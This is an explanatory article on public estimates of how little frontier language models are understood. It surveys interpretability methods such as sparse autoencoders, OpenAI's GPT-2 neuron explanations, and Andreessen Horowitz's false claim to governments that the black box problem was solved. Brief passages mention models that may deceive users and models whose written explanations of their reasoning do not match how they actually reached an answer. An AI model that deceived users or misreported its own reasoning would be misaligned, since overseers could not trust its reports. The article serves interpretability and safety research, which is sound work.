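# Public estimates of how little AI models are understood

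## What an estimate of understanding can measure

Large language models are computer programs that generate text. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the most capable ones, known as frontier models, but nobody at these companies can explain in detail why a model gives one answer and not another. People often call these models black boxes because their inputs and outputs are visible but the reasons for the outputs are not. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Since about 2021, interpretability researchers and the heads of AI companies have said publicly how much of those workings they understand. Some gave figures, such as "a few percent" or a quarter of prompts, and others admitted that they did not know. The figures are hard to compare because they are shares of different things.

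### Why the makers of a model cannot explain it

An ordinary program does what its programmers wrote. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored each position by adding up values for roughly 8,000 patterns it looked for on the board, such as a rook on an open file. Engineers set most of these values by hand. They used an automated tool to tune a few, including the weights for the pawns that shelter a king, but the tool only adjusted numbers whose meaning a person had already fixed. In *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their book on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that Deep Blue's builders could have fully explained what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. The engineers knew what each part was for, but debugging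 was harder because the search ran on many processors at once and small differences in timing could alter the result.

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple mathematical operations whose behavior depends on billions or even trillions of numbers called parameters or weights. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how these weights get their values. Researchers start with random values and give the network a large body of text and the task of predicting the next word. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and this happens trillions of times. No person decides what a particular weight is for. Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher whom the magazine interviewed, compares the process to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how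 it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point, that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

Developers can read all of their own model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. They can also record its activations, the numbers the network produces as it processes each prompt. Neuroscientists have no record this complete for any brain. But a list of billions of numbers is not an explanation, and it helps little in predicting what the model will do with a new prompt.

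It would be too broad, then, to say that nobody understands these models, and it helps to separate three levels:

- **The architecture and the training method.** Developers know these, since they chose them. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, lists what a company such as his own, Anthropic, sets in advance: the basic design of the network, the broad type of data and the training algorithm.
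- **The behaviour.** Anyone with access can test it. One can put ten thousand sums to a model and count the errors without ever looking inside. The count describes those sums, and leaves open what the model will do with a kind of question that nobody tried.
- **The learned mechanisms.** These are the steps by which one particular trained network gets from an input to an output. They are mostly unknown.

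The public estimates concern the learned mechanisms, not the architecture. An engineer can therefore truthfully say both that the architecture is understood and that nobody can tell why the model made a certain mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison of a car's differential, the gearing that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Quantum physics covers everything that happens in a differential, but someone who asks how it works wants to hear about the gears.

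Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's mechanisms as the ability to use knowledge of them to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling the network more precisely. This is a demanding standard, and most of the percentages in public debate do not measure it directly, but measure things that researchers hope will lead to it.

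### What researchers look for inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer the steps a network computes. The natural starting point is the single neuron, one unit of the network with one activation. In models that classify images, some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout. Such neurons are rare in language models, where a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things.

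*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation in which the meaningful unit is a feature, a pattern of activations that corresponds to something a person can name, such as a place or a tone. Geometrically, a feature is a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of many neurons. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Single neurons respond to unrelated things because each takes part in many features. Features also interfere with each other, since one active feature looks like a slight activation of others, but this interference is low as long as most features are off most of the time.

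Elhage and colleagues showed this in a very small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. It is less certain whether large models work the same way. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether superposition is a correct theory of them or only a useful one.

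If features overlap in this way, researchers need a tool to pull them apart. The usual one is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe its two layers. The encoder takes the activations at one place in the model and turns them into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each active feature by its direction and adds up the results, which gives an approximate copy of the original activations. Training makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible, here in the form used in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023):

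loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α · ‖c‖₁

Here x is the model's activations, x̂ is the copy, and c is the list of feature activations. The left term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The right term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the sizes of the feature activations, weighted by α. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy its input by using thousands of features at once, even if none of them meant anything. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. After training, a person or another language model names each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

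Features are the parts, and a circuit is a group of connected features that carries out a step of the computation. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". Researchers find such chains by drawing an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model answered one prompt.

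The copy is never perfect, and the difference between x and x̂ is the unexplained remainder, which researchers also call error or "dark matter". In an attribution graph it appears as error nodes, which carry influence but which nobody can inspect. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that the remainder is not just noise. Much of it can be predicted from the original activations, so the autoencoders seem to miss some structure systematically. The remainder also affects what the model does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that when researchers completely replaced a model's activations with reconstructions from a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, the top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts.

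### Four denominators

A percentage needs a denominator, the whole of which it is a share. Public estimates of understanding have used, or implied, four of them.

**Features.** One measure is the number of features found divided by the number the model has. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) point out in *SynthSAEBench* that nobody knows the second number, so any such share rests on a guess. This includes any share calculated from the counts that Anthropic published for a commercial model in 2024. Researchers also don't agree on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third but warned against settling on one too early. A larger autoencoder also tends to split one feature into several narrower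 ones, so the count depends partly on the tool.

The number of features found is also an unreliable measure of understanding. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that, in tests with labelled images, even an untrained autoencoder matched human concepts better as it grew, because a larger autoencoder has more features that could match a concept by chance.

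**Variance or performance.** An estimate can instead measure how much of the activations the features reproduce. The standard measure is explained variance, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the total variance of the activations. A value of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means the copy is no better than always guessing the average. Researchers can compute this without knowing how many features exist, but it measures the quality of the copy and reveals little about whether anyone can interpret the parts. A stricter version replaces the model's activations with the copy and measures how much worse the model performs. For GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Sharkey and colleagues cite a 10% loss of performance with autoencoders trained on text for one task, and a 40% loss with autoencoders trained on the full range of text.

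Some estimates count the prompts for which researchers can trace how the model arrived at its answer. The "quarter of prompts" figure from 2025 is one example. The result depends on which prompts the researchers choose and what they accept as a satisfactory account. An account of one answer may not apply to similar prompts, because models sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task, as Quanta Magazine reports.

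The same set of graphs can yield different estimates of the share understood, depending on the measure. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scores attribution graphs for 100 prompts in two ways. Its best method scores 0.90 when the measure is how much of each node's incoming influence comes from readable parts of the graph. It scores only 0.62 when the measure counts only paths from prompt to answer that contain no error nodes, because a single error node excludes the whole path.

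**Problems.** An estimate can also measure the share of the faults a model might have, such as a tendency to deceive its users, that researchers can detect. Amodei refers to this share when he gives Anthropic's goal for 2027 as "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Researchers can plant faults in a model and count how many an investigating team finds, but nobody has a list of the faults that arise on their own. This share comes closest to the practical definition of understanding that Sharkey and colleagues use. It also doesn't require a complete account of the model, since one feature may be enough to expose a fault.

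Estimates of how much of a model is understood can vary widely depending on what they measure. Suppose that a model has 1,000 features, and that researchers have found 300 of them, which account for 80% of the variance of the activations. The researchers also try to trace how the model produced its answers to 100 prompts, and succeed with 25. The "percent understood" could be 30, 80 or 25. All three are correct, so a speaker who wanted to reassure an audience could truthfully cite the 80. But none of the figures determines the share of problems that the researchers could detect. If the model has one dangerous behavior, and it depends on features among the 700 not yet found, the researchers may well overlook it.

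### Why common features come first

The gap between 30 and 80 in the example is to be expected from how sparse autoencoders learn. Training reduces their average error over a large body of text. Missing a feature that is active in one sentence in ten million adds almost nothing to that error compared with missing one that is active in one sentence in ten. An autoencoder can learn only a limited number of features, so it reduces the error most by learning common ones.

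Rare features are also slower to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that, for an isolated feature active with probability ρ, averaging over inputs multiplies the training signal for its direction by ρ. The same error therefore leads to a smaller correction when the feature is rarer. In the tests with labelled images, so few photographs showed a bird with purple underparts, one of the labelled concepts, that the autoencoder never formed a feature for it.

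The figures in the invented example can follow from a few simple assumptions. Suppose the second most common feature appears half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on down to the thousandth. The 300 most common features then make up about 84% of all appearances, and the other 700 account for the remaining 16%. If every appearance adds about the same amount of variance, a perfect copy of the 300 would explain about 84% of the variance, and a slightly imperfect copy would explain 80%. The low figure for prompts can follow from the same numbers. If a typical answer depends on eight features, and each has an independent 84% chance of having been found, all eight will have been found in 0.84⁸, or about 25%, of cases.

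Experiments with artificial data, where the true features are known, have produced larger gaps than this. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 features that occurred at very different frequencies and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost exclusively the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%.

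Frequency is only part of the explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally common, the best type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three still found almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. It seems that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input fairly well using the wrong features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found something similar in a test with 16,384 artificial features. The type of autoencoder whose features best matched the true ones was poor at reconstruction, and another type improved its reconstruction without learning the true features. Both experiments assume that features are directions, as the theory of superposition does, but real models may not fit that assumption as well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat their test as a minimum that a method should pass before anyone expects it to work on a language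 model.

The bias towards common features is a drawback when the aim is to detect problems. A fault that appears in one conversation in a million may well depend on features about as rare, and an autoencoder could miss all of them with hardly any effect on its explained variance.

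## 2021 to autumn 2023: the first public admissions

In these years, researchers and executives admitted in general terms that they could not explain their models, and a few small experiments showed how far efforts to explain them had progressed. Nobody estimated what percentage of a language model people understood.

### Chris Olah's interview in 2021

Chris Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020 and then helped start Anthropic. In 2021 he gave a long interview to the 80,000 Hours podcast. Its makers introduced the episode by asking how large machine-learning models work and answering, "In short: we don't know."

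Olah said more specifically that researchers could completely understand small parts of models that classify images. One example was how InceptionV1, a 2014 Google image classifier, recognises a dog's head. One pathway detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right, and each inhibits the other at every step. A later neuron combines the two and responds to a head facing either way. To test such an account very strictly, researchers could set a circuit's weights to zero, write new ones by hand from their understanding of the algorithm, and splice the result back into the network. Olah and his colleagues rebuilt the curve-detecting circuit in this way.

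This standard is far higher than giving a neuron a plausible name, and very little of any network met it. Olah said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. That circuit was about 0.00003% of the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, which had 175 billion parameters. But the circuit came from an image model, and nobody had understood even that much of GPT-3.

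Olah thought the gap might not be hopeless, because features often become clearer as models grow and many circuits are copies of one another. For example, curve detectors for different orientations connect to their neighbours in the same pattern, only rotated, so understanding one is enough to understand the rest. This reduced the work of understanding the curve circuit by a factor of about 50.

Olah had only just begun to work on language models. His team had reverse-engineered a couple of simple circuits in them and found it "quite easy", and he saw no fundamental reason why the approach should fail there. He also thought it reasonable for others to stay sceptical until someone had shown that it worked. Much of the earlier research on language models had looked for where a model represented a known property of language, such as a grammatical category. Olah doubted that any of this research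 had explained the models' mechanisms. Looking only for expected properties can also miss unexpected ones. He gave the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to captions. About 5% of its last layer dealt with geography, which he said he would never have guessed.

The closest he came to a numerical estimate was a forecast of whether the method would scale to large models, the doubt that scared him most. He described himself as more than 50% optimistic and added that the person leading such work was probably "slightly delusionally optimistic". He also saw value in partial success. If nobody could understand a whole model, researchers might still understand one part of it, such as its social reasoning. If that failed too, they might at least catch problems with some probability. Amodei's goal for 2027, to detect most model problems, is an example of this last and most modest kind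 of success.

Two years later, Olah's main worry had changed. In his February 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) said he was fairly optimistic about scale but very worried about superposition. He said it was much more common in language models than in image models because it works best for rare features. Almost any photograph contains vertical edges, but the name "Chris Olah" might appear once in a hundred million words of text. The neurons in language models that did have a single clear meaning mostly represented very common things, such as the phrase "would not".

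This mattered for safety because Olah hoped to be able to say one day, roughly, that a model would never deliberately do a certain thing in any situation. That claim requires knowing all the features, including those that are almost never active. He called the successes up to then "tiny little circuits".

### Bowman and Pichai in April 2023

By the spring of 2023, ChatGPT had made language models famous, and statements about them reached a much larger audience. That April, Sam Bowman, a professor at New York University who was also working at Anthropic, published *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, a survey for policymakers, journalists and other readers outside the field. Its fifth point was that experts could not yet interpret the inner workings of these models. Bowman wrote that coarse tools could test whether a model represents a few particular kinds of information, but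 no technique could satisfactorily show what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model was using when it produced an output. He also warned that methods which seemed to give insight had often turned out to be misleading, and that a model's written account of its reasoning did not reliably match the process that led to its answer.

Bowman also argued that because models have hundreds of billions of connections, any precise explanation of their behaviour would be too complex for a person to follow. This is a stronger claim than admitting that models are poorly understood. Olah's curve detectors are some evidence against it, because a large number of their connections followed one repeated pattern, but it was unknown whether language models contained enough such patterns.

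Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, made the most widely reported admission on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* on 16 April 2023. He said that everyone in the field called one aspect of these systems a "black box". HotHardware's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Issues Dire Warning Over Rapid Rise Of AI* quotes his explanation: "You don't fully understand. And you can't quite tell why it said this". Fox News' *Google CEO admits people ‘don’t fully understand’ how artificial intelligence works* also reports that, according to Pichai, experts had "some ideas" about why chatbots answer as they do.

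Pichai's remark was about the learned mechanisms, and on that point it matched what Bowman had written two weeks earlier. He defended it less convincingly, by saying that nobody fully understands how a human mind works either. That is true, but a brain is much harder to study than a neural network. Olah had listed reasons in his February talk, including that researchers know every connection in a network and its strength, and can give a colleague an identical network to study.

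Alongside the admission, the programme told a more doubtful story. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, described a system that could translate Bengali after very little prompting. In Quartz's retelling, nobody had trained it to know the language. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who had worked at Google, pointed out that the company's published description of PaLM, apparently the model in question, listed Bengali among the languages in its training text. The broadcast set off a wider argument about what chatbots could do, which AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) took up three days later. Google could look up what the model had been trained on, but not why it gave one answer rather than another.

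### GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2

In 2021 Olah said that using AI to interpret AI was not his favourite option, partly because it would combine several immature ideas. OpenAI tried it in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 9 May 2023), which published a written explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, wrote the explanations and helped to grade them.

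The procedure had three steps, which it repeated for each neuron:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 receives excerpts of text that activate the neuron strongly, with the activation marked for each token (a word or piece of a word). It writes a short description, for instance that the neuron responds to references to films, characters and entertainment.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives only this description and some text, and estimates how active the neuron would be at each token.
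3. **Score.** A program compares the estimates with the neuron's real activations. The score is the correlation between the two, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

The reasoning behind the score is that a good description should let a reader predict the neuron. A more direct test would be to put the simulated activations into GPT-2 and see whether its predictions of the next token survive. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the formula, which in simplified form is:

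ablation score = 1 − (change caused by the simulated activations) / (change caused by the neuron's average activation)

A description scores 1 if using it makes no difference to GPT-2's output, and 0 if it does no better than a constant value. This test took a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, after checking that the two measures roughly agreed.

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, says that the "vast majority" of the explanations scored badly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, give the average over all neurons as 0.15. A comparison reported by Atkinson and Feucht suggests that only about 1.5% scored above 0.72. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it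 accounts for, so an explanation scoring 0.8 captures about 64% of the variation in a neuron's activity, and one scoring 0.15 captures about 2%.

Scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply when Bills and colleagues applied the method to larger models. Humans still wrote better explanations than GPT-4. OpenAI said that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and that GPT-4 did not understand many of the interesting ones. Bills and colleagues picked out some subtler neurons, including one that responded to the word "had" only where a text described how things might have gone differently, and another that responded to a break in a regular sequence.

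The 0.3% figure is an imperfect measure of how much of GPT-2 OpenAI understood. The total number of neurons is unusually certain, since anyone can count them, but the scores are harder to interpret. A neuron can score low because GPT-4 described it badly, because GPT-4 simulated it badly from a good description, or because it responds to so many unrelated things that no short description exists. Even a high score can overstate understanding, because the descriptions cover what activates a neuron and leave out what the neuron then does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might signal to later layers that a capital letter should follow or might be counting sentences.

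Four months later, a Stanford-led group tested the best of the explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023). They counted about 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, which was more than OpenAI's "over 1,000" but still under 0.6% of the total. They drew 300 of these at random and wrote new test sentences for each. On average, a neuron activated on only 64% of the phrases that fitted its description, and 50% of the phrases that activated it fitted the description. A neuron for "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday" in one sentence but did activate on part of a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these neurons, a higher score from GPT-4 did not go with a more accurate description (the correlation was −0.1).

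Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong description can score so well. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". The score is based on ten excerpts. Five are chosen because they strongly activate the neuron, so they contain "2000". The other five come at random from a huge body of text and will hardly ever contain "2001", so the mistake will rarely lower the score.

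Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the causal role that their descriptions implied. GPT-2 reliably completes "The year after 2023 is" with the next year. If a neuron represents the year, then replacing its activation with the one it has for a different year should change the answer to match. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested worked this way. This is a bigger problem than the errors in the descriptions for anyone hoping to use the explanations to control a model, because changing a neuron that only activates alongside a concept will not change how the model uses that concept.

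One result in OpenAI's experiment suggested that neurons were the wrong thing to explain. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that GPT-4 could describe well. They started with random mixtures of the neurons in one layer and adjusted each mixture until its activity matched what GPT-4 had predicted from the description. The average score was 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons in that layer. They searched only for directions that were easy to describe, so the result could not show how much of the layer's work such directions cover.

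### One layer of 512 neurons

Anthropic took up that problem in October 2023 with *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Trenton Bricken, Adly Templeton and colleagues, including Olah. The title refers to units with a single meaning. The team trained sparse autoencoders to split all of a layer's activity into features at once, instead of searching for directions one at a time.

The team chose about the smallest language model that could still show the problem, a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained autoencoders of different sizes on the neurons' activations, with between 512 and about 131,000 features, and studied one with 4,096 in detail. Many of its features had a clear subject, such as DNA sequences, legal language, or Hebrew or Arabic script. In a blind comparison, a human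 rater found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. A year later, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found the same for larger models, using a procedure based on OpenAI's.

When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's copy, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. This was much better than any result from the neuron descriptions, but it measured only how well the autoencoder copied the activations.

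The number of features found also depended on the size of the autoencoder. A small one learned a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger one learned three. The third at first puzzled the team, but they found that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. The model did distinguish such strings from other base64, though the smaller autoencoder had not separated them. Bricken and colleagues therefore had no reason to regard 4,096, or any other figure, as the true number of features in their model.

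Commercial models were far larger than the one Bricken and colleagues studied. GPT-3, by then three years old, has 96 layers and about 4.7 million neurons of the same kind, more than 9,000 times as many. Their model also had only one such layer, so no feature could build on the features of an earlier layer, and the long chains of steps that make large models hard to follow could not arise. Anthropic nevertheless confidently predicted that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models would be engineering, no longer science, though nobody had yet tried the method on a model that people used.

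### What AI researchers expected for 2028

In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed the wider profession, collecting answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The survey took place a month before the first claims that the black box problem had been resolved.

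Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a system's particular choice. They defined this as the AI correctly explaining its internal decision-making in a way people can understand, whether or not the decision itself is right. Most respondents thought this unlikely, and 20% gave it better than even odds.

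The question sets a high bar because a system would have to explain itself correctly to an ordinary user. Researchers with special tools might be able to trace a decision years before that. The sample is also limited, since about 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and most AI researchers do not work on interpretability. Still, the respondents build and study such systems, and four in five of them did not think it likely that users would get truthful explanations within five years.

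## November 2023 to mid-2024: the claim that the black box problem was resolved

In the autumn of 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) began telling governments that the black box problem no longer existed. The firm is one of the largest of its kind in Silicon Valley and invests in AI companies. It made the claim to President Joe Biden, a US Senate forum and a House of Lords committee. Each time, the claim was one sentence in a longer argument against restricting open-source AI.

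### One sentence, several governments

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that required the developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, told the Press Herald that the order would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. On 3 November, the firm posted an open letter to Biden on X that set out its objections.

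In the letter, quoted in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, the firm wrote that advocates of safety rules often bring up the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm said this ensured "the integrity of open-source code models".

Besides the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the signatories included the economist Tyler Cowen and John Carmack, a well-known programmer with his own AI startup. The Press Herald also lists Amjad Masad of the software company Replit, Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral and Tobi Lütke of Shopify. The signatory with the most authority on this point was Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. Meta and Mistral both released models whose weights anyone could download, so they had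 a commercial interest in the letter's main argument, whatever their leading figures thought of this one sentence.

On 6 December, Casado took the claim to the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, organised to inform senators about AI. The session was about risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios". The wording in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) was slightly different: "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem". Andreessen had submitted the identical sentence to an earlier session that autumn.

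The Lords committee was holding an inquiry into large language models. Its call for evidence ran from July to September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. Yudkowsky and Soares place the firm's submission after the letter to Biden, which would mean it arrived after the call closed. The submission used the letter's version of the sentence.

Much of the rest of Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* came from the Senate statements, with the name of the country changed. The firm urged the Lords to protect Britain's position, as Casado had urged senators to protect America's lead over China. One passage sent to the Lords still asserted that "America's AI leadership is crucial". The repetition of the black box claim adds little to its credibility, because the firm appears to have written the sentence once and copied it from one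 document to the next, and nobody seems to have checked it.

### Why the argument needed the claim

The sentence supported Casado's argument to the Senate that open-source software is more secure than closed software because a very large number of people can read every line and look for flaws. This familiar argument has some force for ordinary programs, where a line of code determines what the program will do. A reader who knows the programming language can notice that a password check is missing.

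The argument about software does not carry over easily to language models. An open model release is mostly a file of weights, and a person who reads through billions of numbers will not notice a tendency to deceive users. If models are black boxes, having many people read the weights helps little more than having a few do so. By asserting that the black box problem had been solved, Casado could apply the argument to AI models without addressing this difference.

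Casado named no study, method or company to support the claim. Earlier in the same statement, he complained that people who warn of human extinction offer "minimal or no data", and he asked that policy be based on "factual, data-driven analysis".

He could have made a weaker case that was true. Anyone with a model's weights can run it, record its activations and experiment on them, so open models allow far more people to do interpretability research. A demonstration by the independent laboratory Transluce, which Yudkowsky saw in December 2024, is a good example. It concerned a mistake that many language models made at the time, which was to say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta, and went about it in this way:

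1. For every position in the network where an activation can appear, they collected the texts that made it most active.
2. They trained a second AI system to summarise these texts in English, so that each position had a short description.
3. They asked the model which number was bigger, and it gave the wrong answer.
4. They looked up the positions that had been strongly active, especially at the word "bigger". Some of the descriptions mentioned the attacks of 11 September 2001, dates in general, or Bible verses.
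5. They suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, and the model answered correctly.

The descriptions suggest why the model went wrong, since 9.11 does come after 9.9 if the numbers are dates or verses. Suppressing the activations mattered more, because it tested whether they had contributed to the answer or only accompanied it. Yudkowsky writes in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* that he had never before seen anyone debug a language model's thought directly, and that the same fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program. Specialists were still impressed by an explanation of a single arithmetic mistake in a small model a year after a16z told Biden that the black box problem was resolved.

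### What researchers had published by November 2023

The firm never identified its "recent advancements", so the claim can only be compared with what was public at the time. The most recent advance was Anthropic's study of a one-layer model with 512 neurons, published the month before the letter. OpenAI had published descriptions of neurons in the four-year-old GPT-2, most of which scored badly. Nobody had published a comparable analysis of a language model then on sale. Anthropic published its first results for one of its commercial models in May 2024, six months after the letter.

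Some researchers had looked inside much larger models, but only at narrow questions. In July 2023, a Google DeepMind team published a study of how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Google had built for research, picks the right letter in a multiple-choice test once it knows which answer is correct. The team traced this skill to a small number of components and found evidence that some kept track of an answer's place in the list, such as first or third. This explanation worked for the usual labels, A to D, but when the researchers replaced these with random letters, it covered only part of what the components did. The study showed that the methods could run on a large model, which had been in doubt, but it only partly explained even this small skill.

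The field was optimistic at the time, and the firm may have picked up some of that optimism. *The Story So Far*, a later account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls that "spirits were high" after early successes such as finding a feature for God in the 512-neuron model. Anthropic had written that the main remaining obstacle was engineering. But that obstacle still had to be overcome, and Anthropic was predicting, rather than reporting, that the method would work on large models.

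The firm may have meant something other than interpretability research. By 2023, chatbots could fluently explain their own answers, which might look like a solution to someone who used them every day. But Sam Bowman had warned in April 2023 that these explanations do not reliably match the process behind an answer. Companies had also become better at testing how their models behave, but such tests do not show the logic behind a model's conclusions, which was the subject of the firm's claim.

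The claim was false because "resolved" implies that researchers could explain the models in use, and they could not fully explain any of them. Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue for stopping the development of more powerful AI, guess that as of 2025 the field had come between 0.02% and 2% of the way to being able "to tackle the big problems in AI", a hundredfold range. On the same page, they say that researchers have not reached a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had, a figure they say they did not calculate but "stand by". The firm's claim was not a measurement either, but the firm presented it as a fact.

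### The rebuttals

Objections began well before any journalist asked the signatories about the claim. In an item dated 29 February 2024, Scott Alexander, the author of the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported what the Lords had been told and wrote that no AI researcher would support it. He thought the firm either did not understand the basics of a field it was investing in or was committing perjury. He also referred readers to a discussion by another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz. Scene Wiki's *A16Z*, an archive of passages from Astral Codex Ten, preserves the item.

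Alexander was right about the state of the research but went too far in two ways. At least one eminent AI researcher, LeCun, had signed the letter to Biden, which contained the same sentence. Perjury means lying under oath, and witnesses who send written evidence to a parliamentary committee do not normally take an oath.

In June 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely posted on X the answers of people who had made or signed the claim. *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?* quotes Carmack as saying that he "hadn't proofread" the letter. Carmack called the claim "clearly incorrect" but added that the issue did not matter much to him. Casado also acknowledged, when pressed, that the claim was not true.

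Casado's concession counts for more than Carmack's. Carmack had signed a letter whose general aim he supported, and his answer suggests that at least some of the signatures did not show that the signer had checked the details. Casado had submitted the sentence to senators as his own testimony. He also worked for the firm making the claim, so he had good reason to defend it if he could.

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had worked on the Chinchilla study, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, did not address the firm but contradicted its claim in 2024, when he said it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Both men worked for companies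 that sell language models and would have gained from being able to say that their products were understood.

Nanda's judgement is hard to reconcile with LeCun's signature, because LeCun knew enough to recognise the error. He may have signed without reading closely, as Carmack did, or he may have thought the sentence too minor to delay a letter he otherwise agreed with. Yudkowsky and Soares report no comment from him on this.

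They also write that, to the best of their knowledge, neither the firm nor any signatory contacted the US or British government to correct the record. They could have missed a private correction, but the copy of Casado's statement on Schumer's Senate website still contains the sentence, with no note about the retraction.

### Who was to blame

In May 2024, shortly before Lovely's posts, researchers were already arguing about where the firm had got its idea. Stephen Casper, an MIT doctoral student who works on AI safety, published a critique of Anthropic's interpretability research on the day the company released its results for a commercial model. He cited the a16z sentence as an example of the misconceptions that overconfident presentation can produce.

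One reader, who agreed with most of the critique, thought this example unfair. He accepted that Anthropic was overstating the progress and usefulness of interpretability, but said its researchers had never suggested that they had solved the problem, and concluded that the mistake was the firm's. That same day, Chris Olah had told the *New York Times* that "lots of other challenges" remained, although "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". In a section of the new paper on the difficulty of evaluating their results, the researchers also doubted whether their measures captured "the fundamental thing we care about".

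Casper largely conceded the point about caveats, replying that Olah and his colleagues did a good job of noting what remained to be done. He was concerned about what reaches people outside the field. If members of the public or of a government came to believe that interpretability was solved, he expected that headline findings such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" would have contributed. He thought it at least somewhat reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively, so that their statements would be harder to misuse in bad faith, though he recognised that this would be annoying and might not be worth doing.

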